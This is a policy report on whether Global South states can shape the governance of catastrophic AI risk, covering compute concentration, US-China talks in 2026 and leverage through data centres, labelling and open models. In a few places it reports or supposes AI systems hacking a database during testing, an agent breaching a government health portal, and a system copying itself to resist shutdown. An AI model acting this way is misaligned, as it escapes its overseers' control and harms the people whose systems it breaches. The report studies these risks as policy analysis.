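# Global South countries and the governance of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence

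## Which countries, which risks and what counts as influence

A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers have warned that these systems could cause global damage, which would reach countries that had no part in building them. Most of those countries belong to the Global South, a loose name for the developing states of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Their governments have a stake in how the companies and their home states manage the risk, but it is much less clear that they can influence it.

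Scholars had taken up that doubt by 2023, when Abungu, Malonza and Adan published a paper on whether these apparent bystanders could shape the outcome. Diplomats came to the subject later, and in a rush. The United Nations General Assembly opens each session with a general debate, a week or so of speeches by heads of state and ministers. When the debate of September 2026 closed, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, counted 128 delegations that had spoken about AI. Four years earlier, by his count, there had been five, as Global Issues reported in *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). (The debate with five fell about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.)

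Other counts of the 2026 speeches are close to Rahman's 128 of 194 speakers, or about 66%. Anews, in *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026), reported a preliminary figure of more than 60% from Rahman's spokesperson and a separate tally of 122 countries. Rahman's claim that more delegations mentioned AI than climate change is harder to accept, because his own spokesperson said nearly three-quarters of speakers mentioned climate. The jump from five to 128 does not depend on that comparison.

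### The Global South and its disputed edges

The Global South corresponds roughly to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations that began with 77 members in 1964 and now has more than 130. Mexico left the bloc in 1994 when it joined the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, but most lists of the Global South still include it.

China is hard to classify. Its government calls it a developing country and part of the Global South, and the bloc issues joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China". Some Western analysts also count China as part of the Global South. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, names China and India as the only Global South countries on one list of the ten economies with the most AI start-ups.

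This report groups China with the United States as one of the two leading AI powers. Counting China as part of the Global South is reasonable for many purposes, but Chinese companies build some of the systems whose risks are at issue here. If China were included, the South would clearly have influence over AI developers, but we would learn nothing about the influence of countries such as Kenya or Fiji.

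Cai and Guan (2026) also leave China out of their table of Southern countries in *The Differentiated Global South*, even though they work at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote for China's World AI Conference and describe Chinese diplomacy warmly. Their scale of capability has no "high" tier because, they argue, virtually no Southern country approaches the United States or China across computing power, chips, models, capital and standard-setting together.

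Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Group of 77 but have the incomes of rich countries, which also blurs the boundary of the Global South. Cai and Guan concede that Singapore does not fit the usual picture of the South well, and they call the two Gulf states "capital-driven hub states". This report counts all three as Southern, but a deal that Saudi Arabia can make with a chip company is weak evidence of what Malawi could get.

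Cai and Guan sort Global South countries into four types by combining two measures. The first is capability, which covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulators. The second is what a government mainly wants from AI governance.

Most African Union members are "development-first" states, which want AI for farming, health and schools but have little equipment and few regulatory staff. Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are mostly "rule-balancing" states, which have moderate capability and prefer flexible regional guidelines to binding law. India, Brazil and the Gulf states are "sovereignty-shaping" states, which have large enough markets or enough money to press for their own rules. Pacific and Caribbean island states are "external-embedding" states, which largely adopt templates from the European Union, UNESCO or a regional body. A selection of Cai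 and Guan's figures shows large gaps between these groups.

| Country | Type | World rank, government readiness for AI | Population online | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Sovereignty-shaping | 15 | 100% | 60 |
| Brazil | Sovereignty-shaping | 22 | 84% | 214 |
| India | Sovereignty-shaping | 27 | 65% | 296 |
| Indonesia | Rule-balancing | 46 | 73% | 198 |
| Uruguay | External-embedding | 55 | 92% | 10 |
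| Kenya | Development-first | 68 | 35% | 19 |
| Rwanda | Development-first | 74 | 32% | 3 |
| Fiji | External-embedding | 108 | 75% | no figure |

The data centre figures count buildings of any size, whether or not they hold AI chips, and Cai and Guan describe them as estimates from several sources. The types also don't sort countries neatly. Uruguay is in the group with the weakest capability, yet it ranks higher for readiness than every African state in the table. Still, the countries differ so much that "the Global South" will rarely act as one party. Cai and Guan expect loose cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, and think a third pole beside the leading powers is unlikely in the near term.

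India and Brazil are also middle powers, meaning states that cannot match the leading powers alone but have influence in diplomacy or trade. The term also includes countries in the Global North, such as Canada and South Korea.

### How few countries and companies build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building it takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply for training and running AI models. Developers have found that models tend to improve with more data and compute. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report that technology executives therefore conclude that whoever has the most compute will build the most advanced systems. The distribution of compute is thus a fair first guide to who can build frontier AI.

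Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, used customs records to estimate where AI chips went in *Geopolitics of AI*. Much of what is known about this distribution comes from its data. It estimates that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves around 18% for Europe, Japan, the Gulf, India and the rest of the world.

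China's share is less certain than that of the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on the location of large chip clusters in May 2025, also put the United States first, with about three-quarters, and China second, with 15%.

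Ownership is a separate matter from location, since a chip in a Brazilian data centre can belong to an American company. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Model development shows much the same pattern. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, together 42 of the year's 95 notable models. "Notable" is a looser class than "frontier", because Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand and include some for their historical interest or citations. Training compute is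 a stricter measure, and a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch AI's database shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute does not go to the leading frontier developers, though their share is growing. A country with a lot of compute may therefore have no say over a frontier model. According to Stanford HAI, a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the United States and China do not control the whole supply chain. A place that builds few models can still have something that every developer needs. It is not yet clear whether any Southern state is in a similar position.

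### Catastrophic risk and the harms that developing countries raise

Catastrophic risk is the risk of serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale. A chatbot that gives ten thousand people bad medical advice causes real harm, but far too little to count as catastrophic.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, is one path to catastrophe. For example, a system could copy itself onto servers in a dozen countries and keep working towards its goal after its developer tried to shut it down. Nothing on that scale has happened, but Satariano and colleagues report that in July 2026 two AI systems went rogue during testing and hacked into a company's database.

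Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and it can happen even if the AI remains under human control. For example, a model might guide a small group with little training in biology through each step of making a virus that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. People could also use AI to launch a cyber attack on the power grids of many countries.

AI could also cause a catastrophe through conflict between states. For example, an AI system that watches for missile launches could give a false alarm, and a nuclear-armed government with only minutes to decide could fire back at an attack that never happened.

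Leaders of developing countries mostly talk about concerns other than catastrophic risk. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told a Security Council session on AI that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned of inequality, displaced workers and dependence on other people's technologies and rules.

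The 2025 speeches had a similar tone. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* records that Egypt asked for better access to AI and the Philippines asked for safeguards that narrow development gaps. According to Digital Watch's notes on the debate, other states raised disinformation and cybercrime that week.

Bias is also on the list, and it can be quite mundane. Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania wanted software to help decide which roads to repair. Existing programs failed because they had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, while more than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt. The government and a team of scientists had to build a Tanzanian dataset and train a program from scratch.

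A government with two-thirds of its people offline has reasons to give loss of control over AI a lower priority. Cai and Guan observe that most Southern governments need AI governance most urgently for crop warnings, public health, schooling and digital identity, and that rules for high-risk models do not address missing infrastructure.

Judging influence over catastrophic risk, though, requires keeping the two sets of concerns separate. Suppose a group of states wins a fund for capacity building, which is help with the skills, equipment and institutions that a country needs to use and regulate a technology. The fund may do a lot to reduce dependence and bias without changing the chance of a catastrophe. Rahman's figure of 128 delegations covers every kind of worry about AI, and plenty of hope too, so it does not measure concern about catastrophe.

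The categories overlap somewhat. Briceño also said that badly governed AI could "expose critical systems". A model that could bring down one country's hospital network might be able to do the same in many countries.

### Four kinds of influence

A state can affect AI governance by setting the agenda, which means getting others to discuss a subject or to discuss it in certain terms. The 2026 debate is some evidence of this, but speeches alone prove little. Showing that Southern states had set the agenda would require evidence that the leading powers took up the subject because those states had pressed it.

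A state goes a step further when it shapes a text, by getting words added to or removed from a resolution, declaration or treaty. Anyone can check this by comparing drafts, but the new wording may not change anything outside the text. Cai and Guan note that Southern countries have the most voice in forums with high legitimacy but weak binding force, such as the General Assembly, and the least in forums with the strongest binding force.

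The third kind of influence is a change in what a developer or a leading power does. For example, a company might delay a release or let inspectors in, or a government might sign a treaty it had resisted and then comply with it. This kind affects the risk most directly, but it is also the hardest to prove, because one has to know what the company or government would have done otherwise. Achieving it usually takes leverage, the ability to change another actor's conduct by giving or withholding something it wants.

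Finally, a state can block an outcome. Some negotiations require consensus, so any participant, however small, can stop a decision by objecting. A government can also refuse the land, power or licence for a data centre. A state needs much less strength to block something than to build it, but blocking alone cannot produce a safer model.

Cai and Guan say Southern states have "limited but meaningful agency" and list four ways to expand it: presenting AI governance as a matter of development, pooling demands through regional bodies, adapting global principles to local conditions and writing their own rules. Of the kinds of influence described above, these mainly support influence over agendas and texts. None gives a government obvious leverage over a California company deciding whether to train its next model.

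Because of that gap, this report asks three questions about every case: what the Southern states had to bargain with, what they obtained in writing, and whose conduct changed.

A state may also have enough influence to raise a risk but not to lower it. Making frontier AI safer requires changing what a handful of developers do, but one country can make it more dangerous if its lax rules let dangerous development continue after other countries have restricted it.

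Trade in chips shows how this might work without any government intending it. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Any future limit on compute would be vulnerable to such smuggling too.

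A state that can raise a risk can also gain influence over lowering it, if other countries will pay it to close the gaps in its regulation. This works only if the state could really increase the risk. A country with three data centres and a third of its people online has little dangerous development it could offer to stop, so it has little bargaining power unless it holds something else that developers or their governments need.

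## The argument that these countries are bystanders, and the replies

According to the bystander argument, states without frontier AI can have at most a marginal effect on the governance of its catastrophic risks. People tend to assume this without arguing for it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, see the assumption in researchers' choice of topics, since the vast majority of work on governing catastrophic risk from AI dealt with the United States, China and Europe. They also cite a hiring round in which Open Philanthropy, by far the field's largest grant-maker at the time, preferred policy specialists on the United States, the EU, Britain and China. They consider the assumption understandable but mistaken. The argument for it is stronger than they make it sound, though, when its steps are written out.

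### The premises

According to this argument, the danger comes from abilities that a frontier model gains in training, and the developer then decides how to test the model, who may use it and when to withdraw it. Other governments are affected by these decisions but make none of them.

A few firms make nearly all these choices, and the firms answer to two states, which also have most of the world's AI compute.

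The United States and China can refuse any international rule they dislike. A treaty binds only the governments that join it. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, but both countries have a veto there.

The remaining premise is that nobody else can compel them. Suppose Kenya banned a model because its developer had refused outside inspection. The developer would lose a small market and Kenyans would lose the model, but the ban would not delay the next training run. A joint ban by fifty countries would cost the developer more, but the states of the Global South differ so much that it would be hard to sustain.

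If this argument is right, a government like Kenya's or Fiji's can prepare for a catastrophe but can do very little to prevent one. The argument holds even if the leading powers aren't reckless, because everyone's safety still depends on how well they manage the risk, and no one else can prevent the harm if they manage it badly.

Officials in rich countries have practical reasons to act as though the argument were sound. Adan lists three in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), before arguing the other side. First, small groups of similar countries agree sooner. Second, agreement among the few countries that host leading AI companies may be enough, for now, to remove much of the global risk. Third, rules that begin in a small group can spread later. The EU's data protection law did, and the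 plan for a global minimum tax grew from a discussion among richer economies to include more than 130 countries. If AI rules spread the same way, countries in the Global South lose little by joining late.

The argument is most open to attack where it infers that Southern countries cannot influence the leading powers because they cannot compel them. Governments often change course without being compelled, in return for money, market access or support on another issue. Brazil may therefore be able to affect what the United States does even if it cannot force it to do anything. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to add that Southern states have nothing the leading powers want enough to trade for. That is a factual claim, and whether it is true could vary by country.

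### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 fit the argument well. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange on risks and benefits by November, according to a White House fact sheet summarised in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

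The agenda was narrow. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and leader of the American side, expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the incident channel would first require each government to have domestic rules making companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

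Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement bears directly on conflict between states, which is one path to catastrophe, but the account of it comes from an American official's television interview.

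The follow-up exchange promised in September seems to have been a separate event. The Taiwanese UDN report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. So the dialogue had produced one session inside a trade negotiation, a date for the next, and an incident channel whose working details were not yet settled.

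At the same Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, citing Fox News, reports that he has also said he and Xi both want regulations. The two statements are compatible if he means rules that each country writes for itself or that the two agree on together. A voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies fits that reading. Other states are not parties to it and have no legal obligation to invoke if a company ignores it.

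The channel that Trump and Xi agreed connects only Washington and Beijing, so even a country that has suffered an incident has no place in it. Australia, for example, is excluded even though it said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A Chinese commentary account, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), has made a modest suggestion for including other countries. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that the two powers define a major risk and settle how to report one, then suggests that the talks should let more countries' voices be heard.

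All this is good evidence that the two governments intend to keep the main decisions for themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone else could affect those decisions, because it doesn't include a case in which a country with something to withhold made a demand about safety.

### Four claims against the argument

Abungu and colleagues reply with four claims. Three concern how developers build AI and are meant to show that the places that matter are less concentrated than they appear. The fourth concerns diplomacy. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and have enough strategic awareness to understand their own situation.

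A Southern country's domestic rules would matter if highly capable AI were trained there. This could happen if the country built powerful enough supercomputers, or if developers kept renting large data centres and put some of the crucial ones there. India was the main example in 2023. Its fastest machine, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world, Nvidia and the Indian company Reliance were planning a more powerful one, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced more than a gigawatt of data centres there over ten years. Data protection laws might also push developers to train in countries whose data they need.

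The paper makes substantial concessions. It accepts that developers had so far trained close to home, with GPT-4 in Iowa, for instance, and that American regulation would probably remain the main control over American companies, wherever they trained. A host government could add to that control by fining companies that fail to report a large training run, inspecting data centres at random and cooperating with an American or international regulator. The paper also counts any data centre of ten megawatts or more as big enough to train the most capable models. That threshold was defensible in 2023, but frontier training has since far outgrown it, so there are fewer possible hosts than the paper implies.

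In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind they prefer. Workers in Kenya, Uganda and India have done some of this labelling, and one contractor, Sama, reportedly paid labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. The claim that this work makes these countries more than bystanders holds only if RLHF remains crucial to training models and developers keep sending the work to the South.

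Abungu and colleagues propose that governments raise the minimum wage for labelling, require psychological support for the workers and tax the contractors. Each step would make RLHF more expensive, which they think would raise the barrier to building highly capable AI. They concede that many researchers doubt RLHF will play a key part in aligning such systems, that developers are working on methods that use AI feedback instead, and that some of the work already goes to Americans or to freelancers whose nationality is unclear. They also accept that rich companies might pay the extra cost, which would make the proposals "anodyne at best".

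RLHF is used to make models behave better, so a tax on it could also lead a careless developer to do less of it and release the model anyway. The paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that companies would not want to release a severely misaligned model. That may be true, but if developers were reliably that careful, there would be less of a problem to solve.

The third claim is that someone in a Global South country could turn a published model into a dangerous one. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone with enough hardware can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The claim depends on developers continuing to publish powerful models, and on people in these countries having the skill and equipment to modify them.

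The paper's evidence dates from the first wave of such work. One team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the resulting model, Vicuna, at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. The paper also reports that more targeted tests showed imitation models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and not its knowledge. In response, it cites Orca, a later model that was trained on a larger dataset with explanations and did better. The argument doesn't depend on the copy matching another company's product, though, because stripping the safeguards from a highly capable published model would be dangerous enough.

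The claim covers rather few countries. The paper relies on India and Singapore, which ranked second and fourth for talent in the AI index it cites, while South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya ranked 55th, 60th and 62nd. Its remedies include risk assessments by developers who fine-tune advanced models and government approval for the riskiest releases. These need well-resourced and efficient regulators, which the paper admits have "never been a strong suit" of most Southern countries. It replies that places such as India and Singapore run competent agencies when a goal matters enough to them, and gives tax collection as the example.

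**Multilateral rule-making.** The last claim is that Southern states have shaped international rules on issues such as nuclear weapons, climate change and patents on medicines, and could do the same for AI. The claim applies only if international governance becomes an important way of making AI safe, which looks less likely than it did in 2023, at least on the American side. The authors say they reach the claim mainly by analogy. Each analogy needs checking, because winning lighter duties for developing countries, as in the climate talks, is different from getting a great power to restrain its own companies.

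### Weak links and leverage

Two of the claims about training sites, feedback and open models have the same structure. Bad regulation of data centres in India might allow a dangerous training run there, while good regulation would leave the world roughly as safe as if nobody had considered training in India. The same is true of fine-tuning. Good policy in these countries keeps them from adding to the danger, but does not reduce the danger in California and Hangzhou.

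Abungu and colleagues describe part of their programme as making sure that Southern countries "are not weak links for AI safety". Their paper opens with a quotation from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who say that global AI governance must be "watertight everywhere". The risk of weak links gives the leading powers a good reason to care what happens in India. It also weakens the bystander argument, since a country that can cause a catastrophe through neglect is hardly a bystander, but it doesn't by itself give India any say over AI development in California.

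The leading powers might pay for tighter rules there, but they may have cheaper options. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Mint adds that the measure brought closer scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. The United States wanted to stay ahead of China, but the same method would work just as well for a safety rule. The United States can regulate its own technology without a vote in the countries that host the data centres, and hosts that want more chips have a reason to comply.

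This also bears on the 2023 paper's assumption that countries like India were unlikely to lose access to the most powerful chips. They may keep that access, but a country whose data centre depends on an American export licence has less leverage than its land and electricity alone would give it.

Open models are different because no export rule can recall parameters that a company has already published. To control the use of these models, the leading powers would need permanent cooperation from a great many governments. But needing so many governments makes each one's cooperation less valuable. If people in sixty countries could modify a model, one country's promise to police its own developers would remove at most a sixtieth of the problem. The leading powers could also stop their companies from publishing the most dangerous models.

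Labelling work comes closest to ordinary leverage, because a government could in principle withhold it for as long as developers need it and cannot get it elsewhere. The paper treats labelling as a cost that governments could raise, while a union organiser would probably think of a strike. Neither raising the cost nor striking works if the developer can move the contract to another country within a month or have a model do the labelling.

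Only the claim about multilateral rules implies that these countries could influence what the leading powers themselves do, and it is also the only one that rests on history rather than on facts about AI. The 2023 paper therefore refutes the crude version of the bystander argument, that these countries make no difference at all, but not the careful version, that they have no real influence over the leading powers. Refuting that version would take evidence of either an input they supply that is hard to replace or a treaty that moved a great power against its first preference.

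### The objection that development comes first

Some people would object that this whole dispute treats AI catastrophe as a priority only because rich countries chose it, and that rules built around it may slow the development and adoption that poorer countries need. They would argue that needs such as health and schooling are more urgent, because the harm to a patient who goes without a diagnosis this year is certain, while a runaway AI system is a forecast.

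AI could bring large economic gains. Access Partnership, a consultancy, and the University of Pretoria argued in a 2018 report that African countries should concentrate on adopting AI. They cited a projection that AI could double growth rates in countries such as the United States and China by 2035, and reasoned that even a fraction of that increase would transform African economies and drastically reduce poverty. Tight limits on chips or published models could prevent countries from getting these gains, and those with the fewest alternatives would wait longest for them.

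Strict rules on AI may also be unfair to developing countries, because rich countries built their AI industries before anyone proposed such rules, much as they burned coal before anyone proposed limits on carbon. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris climate conference in 2015 that developing countries needed room to grow. Developing countries could make the same argument about limits on computing power.

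Abungu and colleagues worry about this. They call it a narrative, meaning a story that political actors use to win policy fights. As it spreads, governments could come to see highly capable AI as a critical tool for development. They could then support weaker international rules so that progress continues, relax data protection enforcement to attract developers, and tolerate poor labour standards to keep labelling cheap. Each of those choices would make it easier for a company to build and release a misaligned system. African governments had already begun to write AI strategies, set up agencies and look for partners, which Abungu and colleagues take as a sign that the narrative was gaining acceptance.

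If the Southern states have enough influence in treaty talks to strengthen a rule, they also have enough to weaken one, and the climate precedent suggests that a shared belief about growth can determine which they do. The proposed remedy is to include these states early and make sure that decision-makers know the risks, for example through training conferences. That might help where officials have not heard the case. But a finance minister who has heard it and still thinks two decades of faster growth are worth a small addition to a global risk has made a judgment about interests, and more briefing may not change it.

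A better answer comes from a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, accept that development comes first and argue that highly capable AI threatens it. (Their definition of the Global South leaves out Singapore, one of the two main examples in the 2023 paper.)

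One argument, drawn largely from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, is that AI could take away the export work that has helped many poorer countries grow. These countries have sold cheap labour to the world, first in factories and more recently in call centres and software services. AI seems likely to automate office work first, so a company in Ohio that had sent its customer support to Manila may bring the work home and automate it. If AI then makes robots good enough for factory work, low-skilled manufacturing could follow. Export earnings would fall, while the profits would go mostly to countries that own the models and have the infrastructure and skills to use them.

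The other harms build on weaknesses that these countries already have. Highly capable AI could make wars more destructive, and Africa alone had around 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020. It could also help authoritarian governments stay in power longer, manipulate people who place high trust in technology, and further marginalize smaller cultures. If developers cannot make the most advanced systems reliably follow human values, the result could be great loss of life, possibly even human extinction. In Myanmar, less than 1% of people were online in 2011 and roughly 44% were by 2020, which shows how fast a foreign technology can arrive. The internet brought information and business, but also platforms that people used to spread hatred and inflame ethnic violence.

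These are forecasts, and a minister who believes the economic one, that AI will wipe out call centres, may decide either to restrain AI or to adopt it faster than neighbouring countries do. The CIGI paper's argument is stronger because it distinguishes present systems from the future ones that companies are trying to build. A government can want a crop-disease app now and also want limits on training systems that would outdo people at most valuable work. These aims conflict only where a safety rule restricts something the app depends on, such as affordable chips or published models.

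Even if the CIGI paper is entirely right, it gives these countries a reason to care about the development of highly capable AI but no means of influencing it. The paper urges everyone concerned to use whatever levers they have, but these countries may have none.

### The case for including them early

Adan addresses her argument to the officials in rich countries who decide whom to invite. She wrote it in late 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit and around the same time as her paper with Abungu and Malonza. It represents her own view, not GovAI's.

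Adan starts from the premise that AI abilities a few countries have today will probably reach many more, because development gets cheaper, knowledge travels, and resources end up free online. One careless country is enough to create some of the dangers. Her example is a tool that designs biological molecules and would also help someone build a weapon. Such tools need little computing power, so people in many countries may already be able to make one. This is probably the most effective single reply to the bystander argument, because it implies that catastrophic risk can also arise outside the places where companies train frontier models.

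Adan argues that if broad participation will be necessary later, it is worth starting early, because countries that help write the rules are more likely to keep them, while exclusion breeds mistrust. She mentions the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, two projects of large economies that seemingly faltered after they shut others out. These precedents are less clear-cut than they look, because some of the decisive resistance came from rich countries. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

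Exclusion could also drive the South into a rival coalition. China was courting developing countries through its Belt and Road investments, and the BRICS group had announced an AI study group. A Southern government that the United States and Britain won't listen to may turn to China instead. Adan adds that these countries have expertise that rich governments lack, and that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it. The 2023 paper also argues that many citizens of rich countries, including large immigrant communities, would dislike seeing most of humanity excluded.

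The argument for including these countries now because their participation will be needed later depends on when the danger is greatest. If it is greatest when the first systems of a new kind appear and only two or three companies can build them, rules that will need a hundred countries in ten years do little to reduce it. If the danger grows as capabilities spread, early inclusion justifies a slower negotiation.

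The South's bargaining power depends just as much on someone wanting a global regime. Officials who are trying to build one will make some concessions to win wide support, and mistrust makes that harder. An American government that opposes global rules has no such project to protect. It may still respond to the fear of a rival coalition, since it competes with China for almost everything, but the South's bargaining power would then come from the rivalry and would shrink if the two powers settled matters between themselves. In the autumn of 2026, they were partly competing and partly settling matters.

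The host also decides who is included. Adan argues for including these countries, but a government admitted at the host's discretion may be able to speak freely without changing anything. She has to assume that early participation leads to amended texts, and that amended texts change conduct.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers could find substitutes for what these countries supply. Defenders of the bystander argument expect that developers could replace any Southern data centre, mineral supplier or labelling workforce before its loss hurt them. They would be proved wrong if even one developer or leading power changed a safety practice to keep a reliable Southern supply of something it could not replace.

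The positions also differ on how much a great power loses by refusing a rule. If it loses nothing, majorities at the United Nations and speeches at summits only record what others wanted. But a state that faces isolation, lost votes on other subjects or pressure from its own citizens may end up obeying a rule it never agreed to. Earlier treaties and the long talks on autonomous weapons can show how often that has happened.

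They also disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will spread. Someone who expects only a few firms to have them for the next decade will want talks limited to those firms and their governments, while someone who expects them to reach dozens of countries sooner will want those countries included from the start.

If Southern states do have influence, they could use it to strengthen or weaken safety rules. A bloc of governments that values fast access to AI above protection from a remote disaster might trade its votes for chips and training, and the resulting rule could be weaker than the one the leading powers would have written alone.

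## What these countries host and supply: data centres, minerals, data labelling and open-weight models

A government in the Global South could ask AI developers for safer conduct in exchange for something they need and cannot quickly get elsewhere. How much it could ask for depends on who else supplies the input, how long the buyer would take to switch, and what the government would lose by withholding it. These factors differ greatly between a data centre in Abu Dhabi, a cobalt mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and a labelling office in Nairobi.

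### The largest sites and their share of world compute

The biggest AI project in the Global South is a campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5,000 megawatts (MW). Donald Trump and the Emirati president unveiled it in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1,000 MW cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

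No part of Stargate UAE was running in mid-November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimated that the first 200 MW would start running in December and the full 1,000 MW around January 2028. The latest satellite image behind that estimate was a year old, but El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 MW as nearly finished.

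Those 200 MW would power the equivalent of about 253,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a review of the project's American sites, puts worldwide sales at about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Stanford HAI finds that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the world would have about 66 million by the end of 2026, and Abu Dhabi would have 0.4% of them. The full gigawatt would equal a tenth of the capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If growth continued at the same rate until the full site opens in 2028, its share would be less than 1% of the world's total.

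Other Southern countries have large plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects where AI compute will be by 2031, lists the gigawatt-scale announcements.

| Country | Largest announcement | Other announcements of 1,000 MW or more |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5,000 MW | none listed |
| India | 3,000 MW | 1,000 MW and 1,000 MW |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,500 MW | 1,000 MW and 1,000 MW |
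| Brazil | 1,500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Malaysia | several hundred MW | none listed |

In India, Reliance has planned 3,000 MW at Jamnagar in Gujarat, and the Malaysian company YTL has planned a 500 MW park in Johor. The gigawatt-scale announcements in the table add up to 16,000 MW, but announced capacity may not be built. Even in Abu Dhabi, where construction is furthest along, everything beyond the first phase is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

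India, Malaysia and Brazil probably each have a few percent of the world's AI compute at most. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), based on older Epoch AI estimates, shows about 5% for all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union, and that includes Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Gulf states. Africa has even less to offer a developer. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres of any size on the continent, less than 6% of the American total.

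For comparison, the largest AI data centre running in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with a power capacity of about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The next two, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, are also in the United States. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

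### What a host can charge for speed

The Gulf mainly offers electricity, delivered quickly. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid, and a new AI campus can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. According to The National, this coordination is harder for competitors to copy than the energy itself.

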